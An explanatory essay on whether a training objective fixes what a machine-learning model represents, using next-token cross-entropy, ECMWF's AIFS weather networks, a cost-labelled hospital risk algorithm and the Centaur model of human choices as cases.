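# Whether a training objective determines what a machine-learning model is a model of

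## What loss, dataset, prediction and "model of" mean

A language model is the kind of machine-learning system that runs inside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the term two definitions. In one sense, a language model is a kind of agent that carries on conversations and acts in the world. In the technical sense, it is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it.

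Engineers describe a single network as both a "predictor" and an "agent", though the two words seem to describe different things, since a weather forecast only predicts and a travel agent also books the flight. "Predictor" is the technical description and comes from the network's training task. People often say that a chatbot is "only" a next-word predictor because of how its makers trained it. Can a training task settle what the finished system is a model of, or whether "predictor" or "agent" is the right word for it? The question applies to many trained systems besides language models, including networks that forecast the weather and programs that play Go.

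### From a dataset to a trained function

Training starts with a dataset, a stored collection of examples. In supervised learning, the simplest arrangement, each example pairs an input with a label, the recorded value that the system should output for that input. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, use film reviews. The input is the text of a review, and the label, assigned by a person, is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The model is a function from inputs to outputs with adjustable numbers called parameters. The film-review model has seven parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion.

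A loss function scores each output against its label, and training makes that score smaller. One review in the textbook calls a film hokey and second-rate and then admits to enjoying it, and the model gives it a probability of 0.70 of being positive. Using natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.70, about 0.36, if the label is positive, and −log 0.30, about 1.2, if it is negative. Only the label represents what the reviewer felt about the film in this calculation, so if the person who labelled the review misread it, training pushes the model towards the misreading.

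In gradient descent, a program computes how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. For a model as simple as the film-review one, training can't get stuck at a point where every small change raises the loss but a lower loss exists elsewhere. Large neural networks may get stuck this way, as Jurafsky and Martin note, so the final parameters can depend on the starting ones as well as on the loss and the data.

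Gradient descent lowers the average loss over a dataset. The training objective consists of both the loss and the dataset, and either can change without the other.

### Cross-entropy

Language models use a loss called cross-entropy. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. At each position the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact comes next:

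loss = −log *p*(next token)

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's draft of January 2026, a network predicts the word that follows "So long and thanks for" from a toy vocabulary of four words. It gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. The next word in the text is *all*, so the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82. If the next word had been *that*, the loss would have been 2.53.

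The network computes its probabilities from raw scores, one for each word. Gradient descent changes each score in proportion to the correct value (1 for *all*, 0 for the others) minus the network's probability, so the score for *all* rises in proportion to 0.56 and the score for *the* falls in proportion to 0.33. If each score changed by exactly this difference, the probability of *all* would rise from 0.44 to about 0.64. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the parameters that produce the scores, so a correction for one phrase also alters the outputs for other phrases.

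A single example pulls the probability of *all* towards 1. A large body of text (a corpus) does not, because the same words continue differently in different places. Suppose that a phrase occurs a thousand times, with nothing earlier in the text to tell the occurrences apart, and that *all* follows it 700 times and *the* 300 times. A network that gives *all* the probability *q*, and *the* the rest, has an average loss of

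−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

This comes to 0.76 at *q* = 0.9 and 0.69 at *q* = 0.5, and it is lowest, at 0.61, when *q* is 0.7. A perfect minimiser of cross-entropy therefore outputs the frequencies in the data. Statisticians call the quantity that a procedure is set up to estimate the estimand. Here it means the feature of the data that a perfect minimiser of the loss would output. For cross-entropy, that is the whole distribution of next tokens in each context. Other losses have other estimands, as weather networks show. The estimand also depends on the data. In a corpus where the phrase continues with *all* only 400 times in a thousand, it is 0.4, although the formula for the loss is the same.

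### Pretraining, post-training and reward

Pretraining applies this recipe to text. Lambert's talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) gives the usual amount as 5 to 50 trillion tokens, or more. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text serves as the label. The result is a base model, which continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prints what Llama 3.1 405B Base produced after the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and some lines later was discussing plant breeders' rights. An early model in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, instructed to translate "The small dog" into French, returned the English sentence "The small dog crossed the road." This is a reasonable continuation of the text, though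 useless as a translation.

Post-training is all later training of a base model. It usually starts with instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), which keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the dataset. The new dataset contains tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses, and the program computes the loss only on the response tokens. The estimand is still a distribution of next tokens, but now in those responses. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through this stage and others, answers the prompt about 2006 with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and then stops.

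Reinforcement learning uses a number called a reward to score what the system itself produces, without a dataset that lists the correct output for each step. Lambert's book illustrates this with a cart that has a pole hinged on top. At each step the program pushes the cart left or right, and it receives a reward of 1 if the pole stays up and the cart stays on its track. Training adjusts a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, to raise the expected total reward. With language models, the situation is a prompt and the action is usually a whole response. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, or from a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

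Very little of the machinery changes. In Lambert's notation the network is *P*<sub>θ</sub> when he describes pretraining and π<sub>θ</sub> when he describes a policy; θ stands for the parameters, and both expressions are probability distributions over text. The difference lies in what makes one distribution better than another. Take a question with two acceptable answers, A and B, and a dataset in which 70 per cent of the responses are A. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives A with probability 0.7. Now let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.9. The expected reward is *p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1, so the best policy always gives A. Anyone can check the 0.7 against the dataset. The 1 is not an estimate of how often people give answer A, and it would be odd to call it wrong because some people give B. (Training on human preferences normally adds a penalty for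 moving far from the starting model, so that in practice the result lands somewhere between.)

Users interact with a deployed system, which has parts outside the trained function. The operator places a system prompt, a text of standing instructions, before the user's words. A sampling rule then picks one token from the network's distribution, the program adds that token to the text, and the network runs again until it produces an end marker. The sampling rule can change the probabilities a good deal through a setting called temperature. With the same four raw scores for the token after "So long and thanks for", *all* has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. That 0.95 is no longer an estimate of how often *all* comes next in the corpus. In Jurafsky and Martin's account, the operator makes an agent by adding actions, such as a web search, to the tokens the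 network can output, and other programs carry out those actions.

So one network can fit both textbook definitions. It outputs a probability for each possible next token. When a program samples tokens from those probabilities in a loop and connects the network to tools, the resulting system can converse and act.

### Four uses of "predict"

Jurafsky and Martin remark that a model answering a question or following an instruction is "just predicting tokens", as it was in training, and they describe agents in the same way. How much this tells us about what the model is a model of depends on what "predict" means, and the word has at least four uses.

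In machine learning, to predict is to give an output for an input. The film-review model predicts the class of a review that somebody has already written, and a spam filter predicts whether an email is spam. Likewise, a chess program predicts a move and the cart's policy predicts a push. Every trained network predicts in this sense, so the word doesn't distinguish predictors from agents. Read this way, the textbook's remark is true but is a fairly weak claim.

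"Predict" can also mean to estimate something that has a true answer, such as the number of sweets in a jar. The answer may already exist in a finished text. Claude Shannon had people guess a hidden text one letter at a time. In the example that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the player got THE straight away, needed to be given the first three letters of ROOM, and then guessed the M. Pretraining works in the same way, because the next token is already in the file. A chatbot's reply to a new question is a harder case. No existing text supplies the right next token, and people dispute what, if anything, the network's probabilities then estimate.

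Outside machine learning, "prediction" usually means forecasting the future, as when a tide table forecasts tomorrow's high water. A forecast is also an estimate, but the event that will confirm or refute it has not happened yet.

Finally, a person may aim to predict correctly, and choose actions because they will make a prediction come true. Shannon's players presumably wanted to guess well, whereas a tide table has no aims. This aim can affect how someone acts. For example, someone who has bet that a meeting will end by four has a reason to stop asking questions at ten to four. A low loss on a fixed dataset is no evidence of such an aim, because the network's outputs could not have changed the next token in the file.

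A predictor, in the strict sense, is a system whose outputs are estimates that can be checked against facts. An agent is a system whose outputs are selected for their effects, either by training or by the system's own computation. A system can be both, as the person with the bet on the meeting is.

### Four answers to "a model of what?"

A café owner trains a program on past sandwich sales to learn how many sandwiches to make each morning. On one view, the program is a model of the estimand, the quantity being estimated. Here that is some feature of the recorded sales on days like tomorrow, such as their average.

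The owner, though, calls it a model of demand. Demand is the named target, which is what the builders or users say the model is about. On a day when the café sold all 40 of its sandwiches by noon, demand was probably higher than 40, but the label is 40. Fitting the program more closely to the sales figures will not by itself close the gap between sales and demand.

Another approach is to examine a system's internal structure and identify what it matches. The map of the London Underground matches the order of the stations and the connections between the lines, but not the distances, so on this approach it is a model of the connections. It would match them just as well if it had been printed only as decoration. Researchers look for such matches in trained networks. Jurafsky and Martin cite studies finding that the vectors inside language models implicitly encode the grammatical structure of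 a sentence, and that some components link the object of a verb back to the verb, although no label in pretraining identifies verbs or objects. The weakness of this approach is that matches can be easy to find. A plan of a town with a regular street grid, for example, fits every other town with the same grid.

The remaining answer appeals to history: a system is a model of whatever its internal states were selected to track. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms, and the manufacturer put it there for that reason. The strip also bends if someone puts a lamp beside it, but most people would say that the thermostat has then misread the room, not that it has read the lamp correctly. Selection explains this verdict because it gives the strip a function that it can fail to perform. In a trained network, gradient descent does the selecting by keeping the parameters that lowered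 the loss. This can leave the function unclear, because if two features of the world went together throughout the training data, a state that tracked either one would have lowered the loss equally well.

For a program that reads handwritten digits on envelopes, the four answers are much the same, so there is no reason to ask which one is meant. They differ for other systems. For weather networks, changing the loss function is enough to make them differ, even though the archive of past weather and the name "forecast" stay the same.

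## Weather networks: how the loss chooses what is forecast

Suppose that when the morning weather map has a certain pattern, a town stays dry on eight days out of ten and gets 10 mm of rain on the other two. A network must use the map to predict the day's rain as a single number. Even with a perfect record of such days, the best number depends on the loss function.

### The mean, the median and other single numbers

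Squared error is the square of the gap between the forecast *x* and the rain *y* that falls. Its average over these days is

0.8*x*² + 0.2(10 − *x*)² = 16 + (*x* − 2)²

The average squared error is lowest at 2 mm, the mean. The same holds for any distribution with a mean *m*. The error *y* − *x* is the sum of (*y* − *m*) and (*m* − *x*), and after squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes because *y* − *m* averages zero. That leaves the variance of *y*, which no forecast can change, plus (*m* − *x*)², which is zero when *x* = *m*. So a perfect minimiser outputs 2 mm on every such day, even though exactly 2 mm of rain never falls.

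Absolute error is the size of the gap, without squaring. Raising the forecast slightly lowers this loss on days that turn out wetter than the forecast and raises it by the same amount on all the others. The change helps only while more than half the days are wetter than the forecast, so the best forecast is the median, which here is 0 mm.

A quantile loss weights the two kinds of error differently. For the 90% quantile, each millimetre of rain above the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss, and each millimetre of forecast above the rain adds 0.1. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the loss as long as more than a tenth of the days are wetter than the forecast. A fifth of the days are wetter than any forecast below 10 mm, so the best forecast is 10 mm. An engineer who sizes storm drains might well prefer this forecast to the other two.

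Professional forecasters face the same ambiguity. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quotes a complaint by three economists that forecasters are told to "predict" an outcome without being told which feature of their beliefs to report. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true mean, while another gave 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. With the same knowledge of the process, the informed forecaster reduced her error to 0.86 by giving the median instead, which was 0.455 times the mean.

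Changing the loss does not always change the estimand. Squared error is one of a large family of losses that the mean minimises. Gneiting gives the general form of these losses, a result he credits to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1971. The estimand also depends on the form of the label. If the archive records only 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one, squared error leads to 0.2, the probability of rain.

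### Scoring a whole distribution

A network can also output a probability for each amount of rain. A scoring rule then compares the forecast distribution with the single outcome that occurs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, is strictly proper.

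Some scoring rules that look sensible are not proper. Suppose a forecast's score is the probability it gave to what happened, and higher scores are better. In the rainy town, a forecast that gives dry weather the probability *p* scores 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) on average. This is highest at *p* = 1, so a forecaster who believes the chance of a dry day is 0.8 gets the best average score by saying that dry weather is certain. Gneiting and Raftery tried a version of this rule on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the runs varied too little to match the real errors. Forecasts scored best under this rule when they used only 0.05 times the spread of the runs. Under four proper rules, they scored best when the spread was increased, by factors from 1.62 to 2.41.

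Savage also described the general form of proper rules for a finite list of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery made that description rigorous. For a yes-or-no event, any curve that bends upwards over the probabilities from 0 to 1 gives a strictly proper rule. When the true probability is *q*, the expected score of a forecast *p* is the height at *q* of the straight line that touches the curve at *p*. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at *p*, so the forecaster gets the highest expected score only when *p* = *q*.

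For quantities such as rainfall, meteorologists often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Written as a loss, it is

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

where *y* is the outcome, *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E stands for the average over those draws. The opening term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The other term gives back half the average distance between two draws, which stops the score from favouring forecasts with too little spread.

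If the forecast is the true distribution, a draw from it differs from the day's rain by 10 mm with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the two are 3.2 mm apart on average. Two draws from the forecast are also 3.2 mm apart on average, so the expected score is 3.2 − 3.2/2 = 1.6. A flat forecast of "0 mm" has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error, which averages 2.0. A flat forecast of "2 mm" has an average CRPS of 3.2. A forecast that gives 10 mm the probability *q* and 0 mm the rest has an expected CRPS of 1.6 + 10(*q* − 0.2)², which is lowest when *q* is the true probability, 0.2.

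| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | 90% quantile loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 20 | **2.0** | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 mm | **16** | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 mm | 80 | 8.0 | **0.8** | 8.0 |
| 0 mm with probability 0.8, 10 mm with probability 0.2 | – | – | – | **1.6** |

*Expected loss in the rainy-town example. Bold marks the lowest value in each column.*

### AIFS Single and AIFS ENS

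The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two networks in its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) that differ mainly in their loss. AIFS Single, which went into operation in February 2025, is trained with a squared-error loss and produces one forecast. AIFS ENS is trained with a loss based on CRPS and produces an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same period. It went into operation on 1 July 2025, producing 51 forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025).

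The training data are nearly the same. Both networks learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather, and then from the analyses that ECMWF makes each day to start its physics-based model. For version 1.1 of AIFS Single, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, give the years as 1979–2022 for ERA5 and 2016–2022 for the daily analyses. For AIFS ENS, Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, give 1979–2017 and 2016–2023. (A later page from ECMWF puts the ERA5 years for AIFS ENS at 1979–2022 as well.)

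The two networks also have similar architectures. An encoder compresses the weather on a grid with points about 30 km apart to a coarser internal grid, a transformer with 16 layers processes it, and a decoder returns it to the fine grid. The input is the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and the output is the state six hours ahead. For longer forecasts, the program feeds each output back in as input for the next step. Late in training, both networks are trained on forecasts made this way for up to 72 hours ahead.

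AIFS ENS also receives random noise in its middle layers, because without it the same input would always give the same output. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe the training. For each date, the high-resolution version runs twice with different noise, and the loss compares the two forecasts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with the one recorded state *y*. The ordinary CRPS favours too little spread when the ensemble is this small. A corrected "fair" version is

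½(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*| − |*x*₁ − *x*₂|)

If *x*₁ equals *y*, this is zero whatever *x*₂ is, so *x*₂ could be arbitrarily far from *y* without increasing the loss. Lang and colleagues therefore used a blend of 95 per cent fair and 5 per cent ordinary CRPS.

Training on squared error should produce blurred maps as the lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks) grows. Suppose a 10 mm shower is equally likely to hit either of two neighbouring towns. A forecast that picks one town is right half the time. When it is wrong, it is off by 10 mm in both towns, for a total squared error of 200, so its average is 100. A forecast of 5 mm in each town always has a total squared error of 50, so it scores better even though that outcome cannot occur. At short lead times there is little blurring because a storm's position is fairly certain.

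Lang and colleagues found this pattern in forecasts of wind at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, that started on 1 March 2024. By day 10, the network trained with squared-error loss had visibly lost small-scale detail, while individual members of the CRPS-trained ensemble had not. Averages over 12 starting dates showed the same result for temperature. The loss may not fully explain the difference, because AIFS ENS also smoothed the input state before adding the forecast change to it. Without this step, its maps became too rough at long lead times.

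Skies at weather stations are mostly either clear or overcast. Moldovan and colleagues report that AIFS Single forecasts clear and overcast skies too rarely and half-covered skies too often, as expected of a network that outputs the mean of the possible outcomes.

The squared-error loss only partly explains the excess drizzle in AIFS Single. An earlier version forecast far too much rain below 1 mm, much as the 2 mm in the example would suggest. Moldovan and colleagues kept the loss but added a final step that turns any negative rainfall into zero during training, and the excess drizzle largely disappeared. When they retrained the new version without this step, its rain forecasts were again about as good as the old version's. Much of the old drizzle therefore came from the network's difficulty in outputting an exact zero. AIFS ENS, which was trained with a CRPS loss, had a related fault and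 forecast traces of rain over deserts.

Both networks do well by the usual measures. Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS Single's forecasts for the northern hemisphere in 2023 stayed as accurate as the physics-based model's for 12 to 24 hours longer, measured by the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal weather. Lang and Magnusson report that AIFS ENS improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25 per cent for the upper air. It did worse at high altitudes and for wind near the ground, and for several variables its members differed more than its errors justified. Lang and Magnusson suspect the cause is the starting conditions, which ECMWF borrowed from the physics-based ensemble.

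These results don't show which network is better, and the answer would depend on the score used. Averaging the members of AIFS ENS gives an estimate of the mean, which AIFS Single outputs directly, but the mean alone isn't enough to work out the chance of a storm.

### From GraphCast to the systems of 2026

Google DeepMind's earlier systems went through the same change. GraphCast had a squared-error loss and produced smooth maps. Its successor, GenCast, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in many steps into one possible state of the weather. Diffusion models usually have a squared-error loss too, but they are trained to recover a clean map from one with noise added. After many small corrections, the output is a sample from a distribution instead of a mean.

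CRPS training reaches a similar result with one run of the network per six-hour step, whereas a diffusion model needs many. According to Lang and Magnusson, it was also more accurate in ECMWF's tests, and NVIDIA has adopted it for FourCastNet 3 and Google DeepMind for Functional Generative Networks. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF replaced AIFS ENS with a second version, which has a new multi-scale loss, includes the limits on rainfall that had worked in AIFS Single, and no longer smooths the input state. ECMWF stopped running its experimental copy of GraphCast at the same time.

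### What the loss leaves open

The results about means and medians describe a perfect minimiser, which can output any forecast for any input and has enough data for all of them. Real networks are more limited, so two losses with the same estimand can lead to different forecasts. The same thing happened in the pressure experiment, where Gneiting and Raftery used bell-shaped forecasts with a fixed centre and adjusted only their width. All four proper rules have the true distribution as their estimand, but none of the allowed forecasts could match it exactly. The best width was 1.62 times the original spread under CRPS and 2.41 times under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to what happens.

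CRPS also does not fully determine the forecast, even for a model that minimises it perfectly, because it scores one number at a time. If the shower will hit one of two towns, an ensemble could put it in the first town in half its members and in the second town in the rest. Another ensemble could have rain in both towns in half its members and in neither in the rest. Both ensembles give each town the right chance of rain, so their town-by-town scores are equal, but only the first describes weather that can happen. Something besides the score at single points must therefore contribute to the realistic maps from AIFS ENS. Training over several steps may help, since an impossible map is a poor starting point for forecasting the next six hours.

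The estimand also does not describe what goes on inside the network. Moldovan and colleagues took their trained network, removed the step that sets negative rainfall to zero, and looked at the raw values. These were strongly negative over the Sahara and rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain, as if they measured how far a place was from having rain. The loss could not have rewarded this pattern directly, because training set every negative value to zero before computing the loss. A network that produced arbitrary negative values at dry points would have had an equally good rain score.

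Learned weather models can also do worse on inputs unlike their training data. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model in 2026, the analyses that start each forecast changed slightly. ECMWF found that the first version of AIFS ENS did worse with the new analyses, and had to fine-tune the second version on them. But AIFS Single forecast the record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model did, although Moldovan and colleagues say the training data held no clear precedent for it.

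## A hospital algorithm and a model of human choices: when the named target is not the trained one

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex medical needs. The help is expensive, so the systems use software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. One widely used tool's stated goal is to predict health needs, but its maker trained it to predict each patient's costs.

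For the weather networks, engineers changed the loss and kept the data nearly the same. In the hospital case, the loss can stay as it is because the problem is the label.

### Predicting cost and ranking by need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' later medical records and insurance bills. The tool uses a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to forecast a patient's total cost in the following year. The hospital automatically referred patients scoring above the 97th percentile to its programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

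A score is well calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E[outcome | score, Black] = E[outcome | score, white]

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar showed the same pattern, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

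The two results are consistent because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty with transport or childcare, discrimination by doctors, and lower trust in medicine.

Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending a year in one group of patients and $1,600 in another. A perfect model of cost would then forecast $8,000 both for people with four illnesses in the first group and for people with five in the second. As with the café's sales figures, fitting the label more closely will not close the gap between cost and illness, and here the gap is larger for one group than for the other.

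Cost was an understandable choice of label. The programme exists partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries measured accuracy at predicting cost when it evaluated the ten most widely used tools. The hospital's tool did well by that measure.

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

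| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | **16.5%** | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | **21.5%** | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | **14.8%** | 26.7% |

*The 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores under each label: how much of each outcome they accounted for, and how many of them were Black. Bold marks the highest value for each outcome.*

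Each model was the best at finding the patients with high values of its own label. The choice of label makes a fairly small difference to accuracy, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom one.

The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. Obermeyer and colleagues started with the patients the original tool placed above the 97th percentile, then replaced healthier white patients near that threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no forecast made a year earlier could fully match.

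Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. The tool's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. When the maker and the researchers replaced the label with one that combined health and cost, and kept the rest of the method, the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84 per cent.

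A place in the programme should go to whoever will benefit most from it, which depends on how each patient would do with and without the programme. Even a count of chronic conditions doesn't measure that benefit. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and using a better label for need doesn't test that assumption. The count also depends on diagnosis, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have conditions that nobody has recorded.

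### Centaur

Obermeyer and colleagues could discover the gap between cost and need because the hospital also kept records of illness. Psychologists who study how people think have no comparable record of the thinking itself, and much of their evidence is the choices people make.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present a language model called Centaur as a model of human cognition. They made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset they compiled of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments on subjects such as memory, gambling and learning from rewards. They wrote out each participant's whole session as text, with the instructions, the choices and any feedback.

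As in instruction tuning, the loss was cross-entropy on the response tokens alone, which here record people's choices. The model is therefore trained to estimate the distribution of human choices, given the instructions and everything earlier in the session. Fine-tuning kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the originals.

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They compared Centaur with Llama and with 14 existing cognitive and statistical models, most of them designed for one kind of task. Centaur predicted better than the specialised models in every experiment but one. They also tested Centaur on experiments unlike any in its training data. One retold a familiar task with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another, called Maggie's farm, added a third option to a two-option gambling task.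 A third used questions based on a law school admission test to study logical reasoning, which no study in Psych-101 covers.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

*Average cross-entropy per human response. Lower is better.*

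A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.64 on average (geometric mean), a moderate gain over the specialised models' average of about 0.57. The gap on Maggie's farm is large partly because the specialised model predicted poorly there. The researchers had fitted it to the two-option task, and its loss of 0.98 is only slightly better than the 1.10 from giving three options equal probability.

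In other tests, Centaur completed whole experiments with its own earlier choices fed back to it as input. On one gambling task, its scores were close to people's. In a task that separates participants who repeat whatever was rewarded from those who plan ahead, its runs included both types and mixtures of the two, so it was not just reproducing an average participant. Its uncertainty about a choice also helped to predict how long people took to make it, although the training loss covered only the choices. A statistical model of response times explained 87 per cent of the variation using Centaur's uncertainty, compared with 77 per cent using the specialised models' uncertainty.

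Centaur's internal states also predicted brain activity, as measured by scans, better than Llama's did during the planning task. When people read sentences, the improvement over Llama was tiny and not statistically significant at any single layer. Better prediction of brain activity is some evidence about process, but it can also arise because the model's internal states and the brain activity both carry information about the same task.

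### What Centaur's critics dispute

The preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) called the system "the first foundation model of human cognition." The published paper calls it "a foundation model," and both versions leave the step from Centaur to a unified theory of cognition for future research.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, doubt that Centaur leads towards such a theory. They value the dataset but argue that Centaur is heading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms that psychologists could recognise. They contrast it with Soar and ACT-R, two computer models of the mind with explicit parts for functions such as memory. Theories of this kind rule out some results. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Orr and colleagues say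 Centaur could easily reproduce such a result.

One result in Binz and colleagues' paper seems to count against Orr and colleagues' objection. In simulated runs of a study about economic games, Centaur had to predict the moves of other players. Like the original participants, it did much better with human players (64 per cent correct) than with artificial ones whose moves had matching statistics (35 per cent). So the finished Centaur does not predict every pattern of choices equally well. But the objection also applies to the method. If Psych-101 had contained people with impossible memories, the same fine-tuning would probably have produced a good model of them. A low loss shows that the network has captured regularities in the data, but not which mental processes produced them, since different processes can lead to the same choices. For example, if a shop keeps its cheapest wine on the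 bottom shelf, a shopper who always buys the cheapest wine makes the same choices as one who always buys from the bottom shelf.

Two of the other objections are weaker. Orr and colleagues call Centaur's generality partly an illusion because it performs only one task, estimating the next token. Every language model of this kind performs only that task, whatever it can do, so the objection tells us little about Centaur in particular. They also point out that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for each recorded choice. But fine-tuning trained only about ten new parameters per choice, and a model that had merely memorised its data would have done poorly in the tests on new participants.

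Orr and colleagues' point about the experiments is harder to answer. Many of the original participants looked at pictures or responded under time pressure, while Centaur reads a description. They note that nobody has tested whether people given the text version choose the same way. So Centaur is trained to predict the choices people made in the original experiments from written descriptions of those experiments.

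*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also disputes that matching behaviour indicates matching mechanisms, and calls for careful examination of the training dataset. Binz and colleagues report one relevant check in their preprint. They looked for signs that Llama had memorised the experiments during pretraining and found none, but they checked each text only up to the first human choice.

Binz and colleagues give an example of using Centaur that is perhaps the best argument for its value to psychology. Participants had to choose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, suggested that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formal model, then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formal model did not. In these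 cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised model that blends the two rules fitted the data about as well as Centaur (71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better). The proposed account of how people think is in the revised model, and the researchers used Centaur to find which choices were predictable.

### Similarity, construal and licensed inference

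Philosophers of science have tried to say what makes one thing a model of another. Kieval compares several accounts in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026). The hospital tool and Centaur are useful tests of these accounts.

One proposal is that a model represents whatever it resembles closely enough. The hospital score tracks both cost and illness, because sicker patients usually receive more care, but it tracks cost more closely. If similarity alone decides, the score is a good model of cost that the hospital has mistaken for a model of illness. Centaur resembles people most in the choices it makes, and there is much weaker evidence that it arrives at them in a similar way.

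Michael Weisberg's account still relies on similarity between model and target, but it also gives the modeller a role. Users adopt a construal of the model, which includes an assignment of parts of the model to parts of the target. If the hospital assigns the score to need, the score is a model of need, and an inaccurate one for Black patients. This matches the ordinary judgement that the tool was wrong about those patients. But a construal is easy to change. If the maker renamed the score "expected cost", the errors about need would no longer count as errors of the model, even though no parameter had changed. Centaur's users can likewise assign its output tokens to human choices, but they have no agreed assignment for its billions of parameters.

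On a third view, which Kieval attributes to Mauricio Suárez among others, representation depends on the inferences people may draw from the model about its target. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), whose version Kieval discusses in detail, require these inferences to be scientifically justified. Users must be able to derive a conclusion from the model, and no facts may defeat that conclusion. Users must also interpret the model's parts using what they know about the target, show that this interpretation bears on their question, and justify their measurements.

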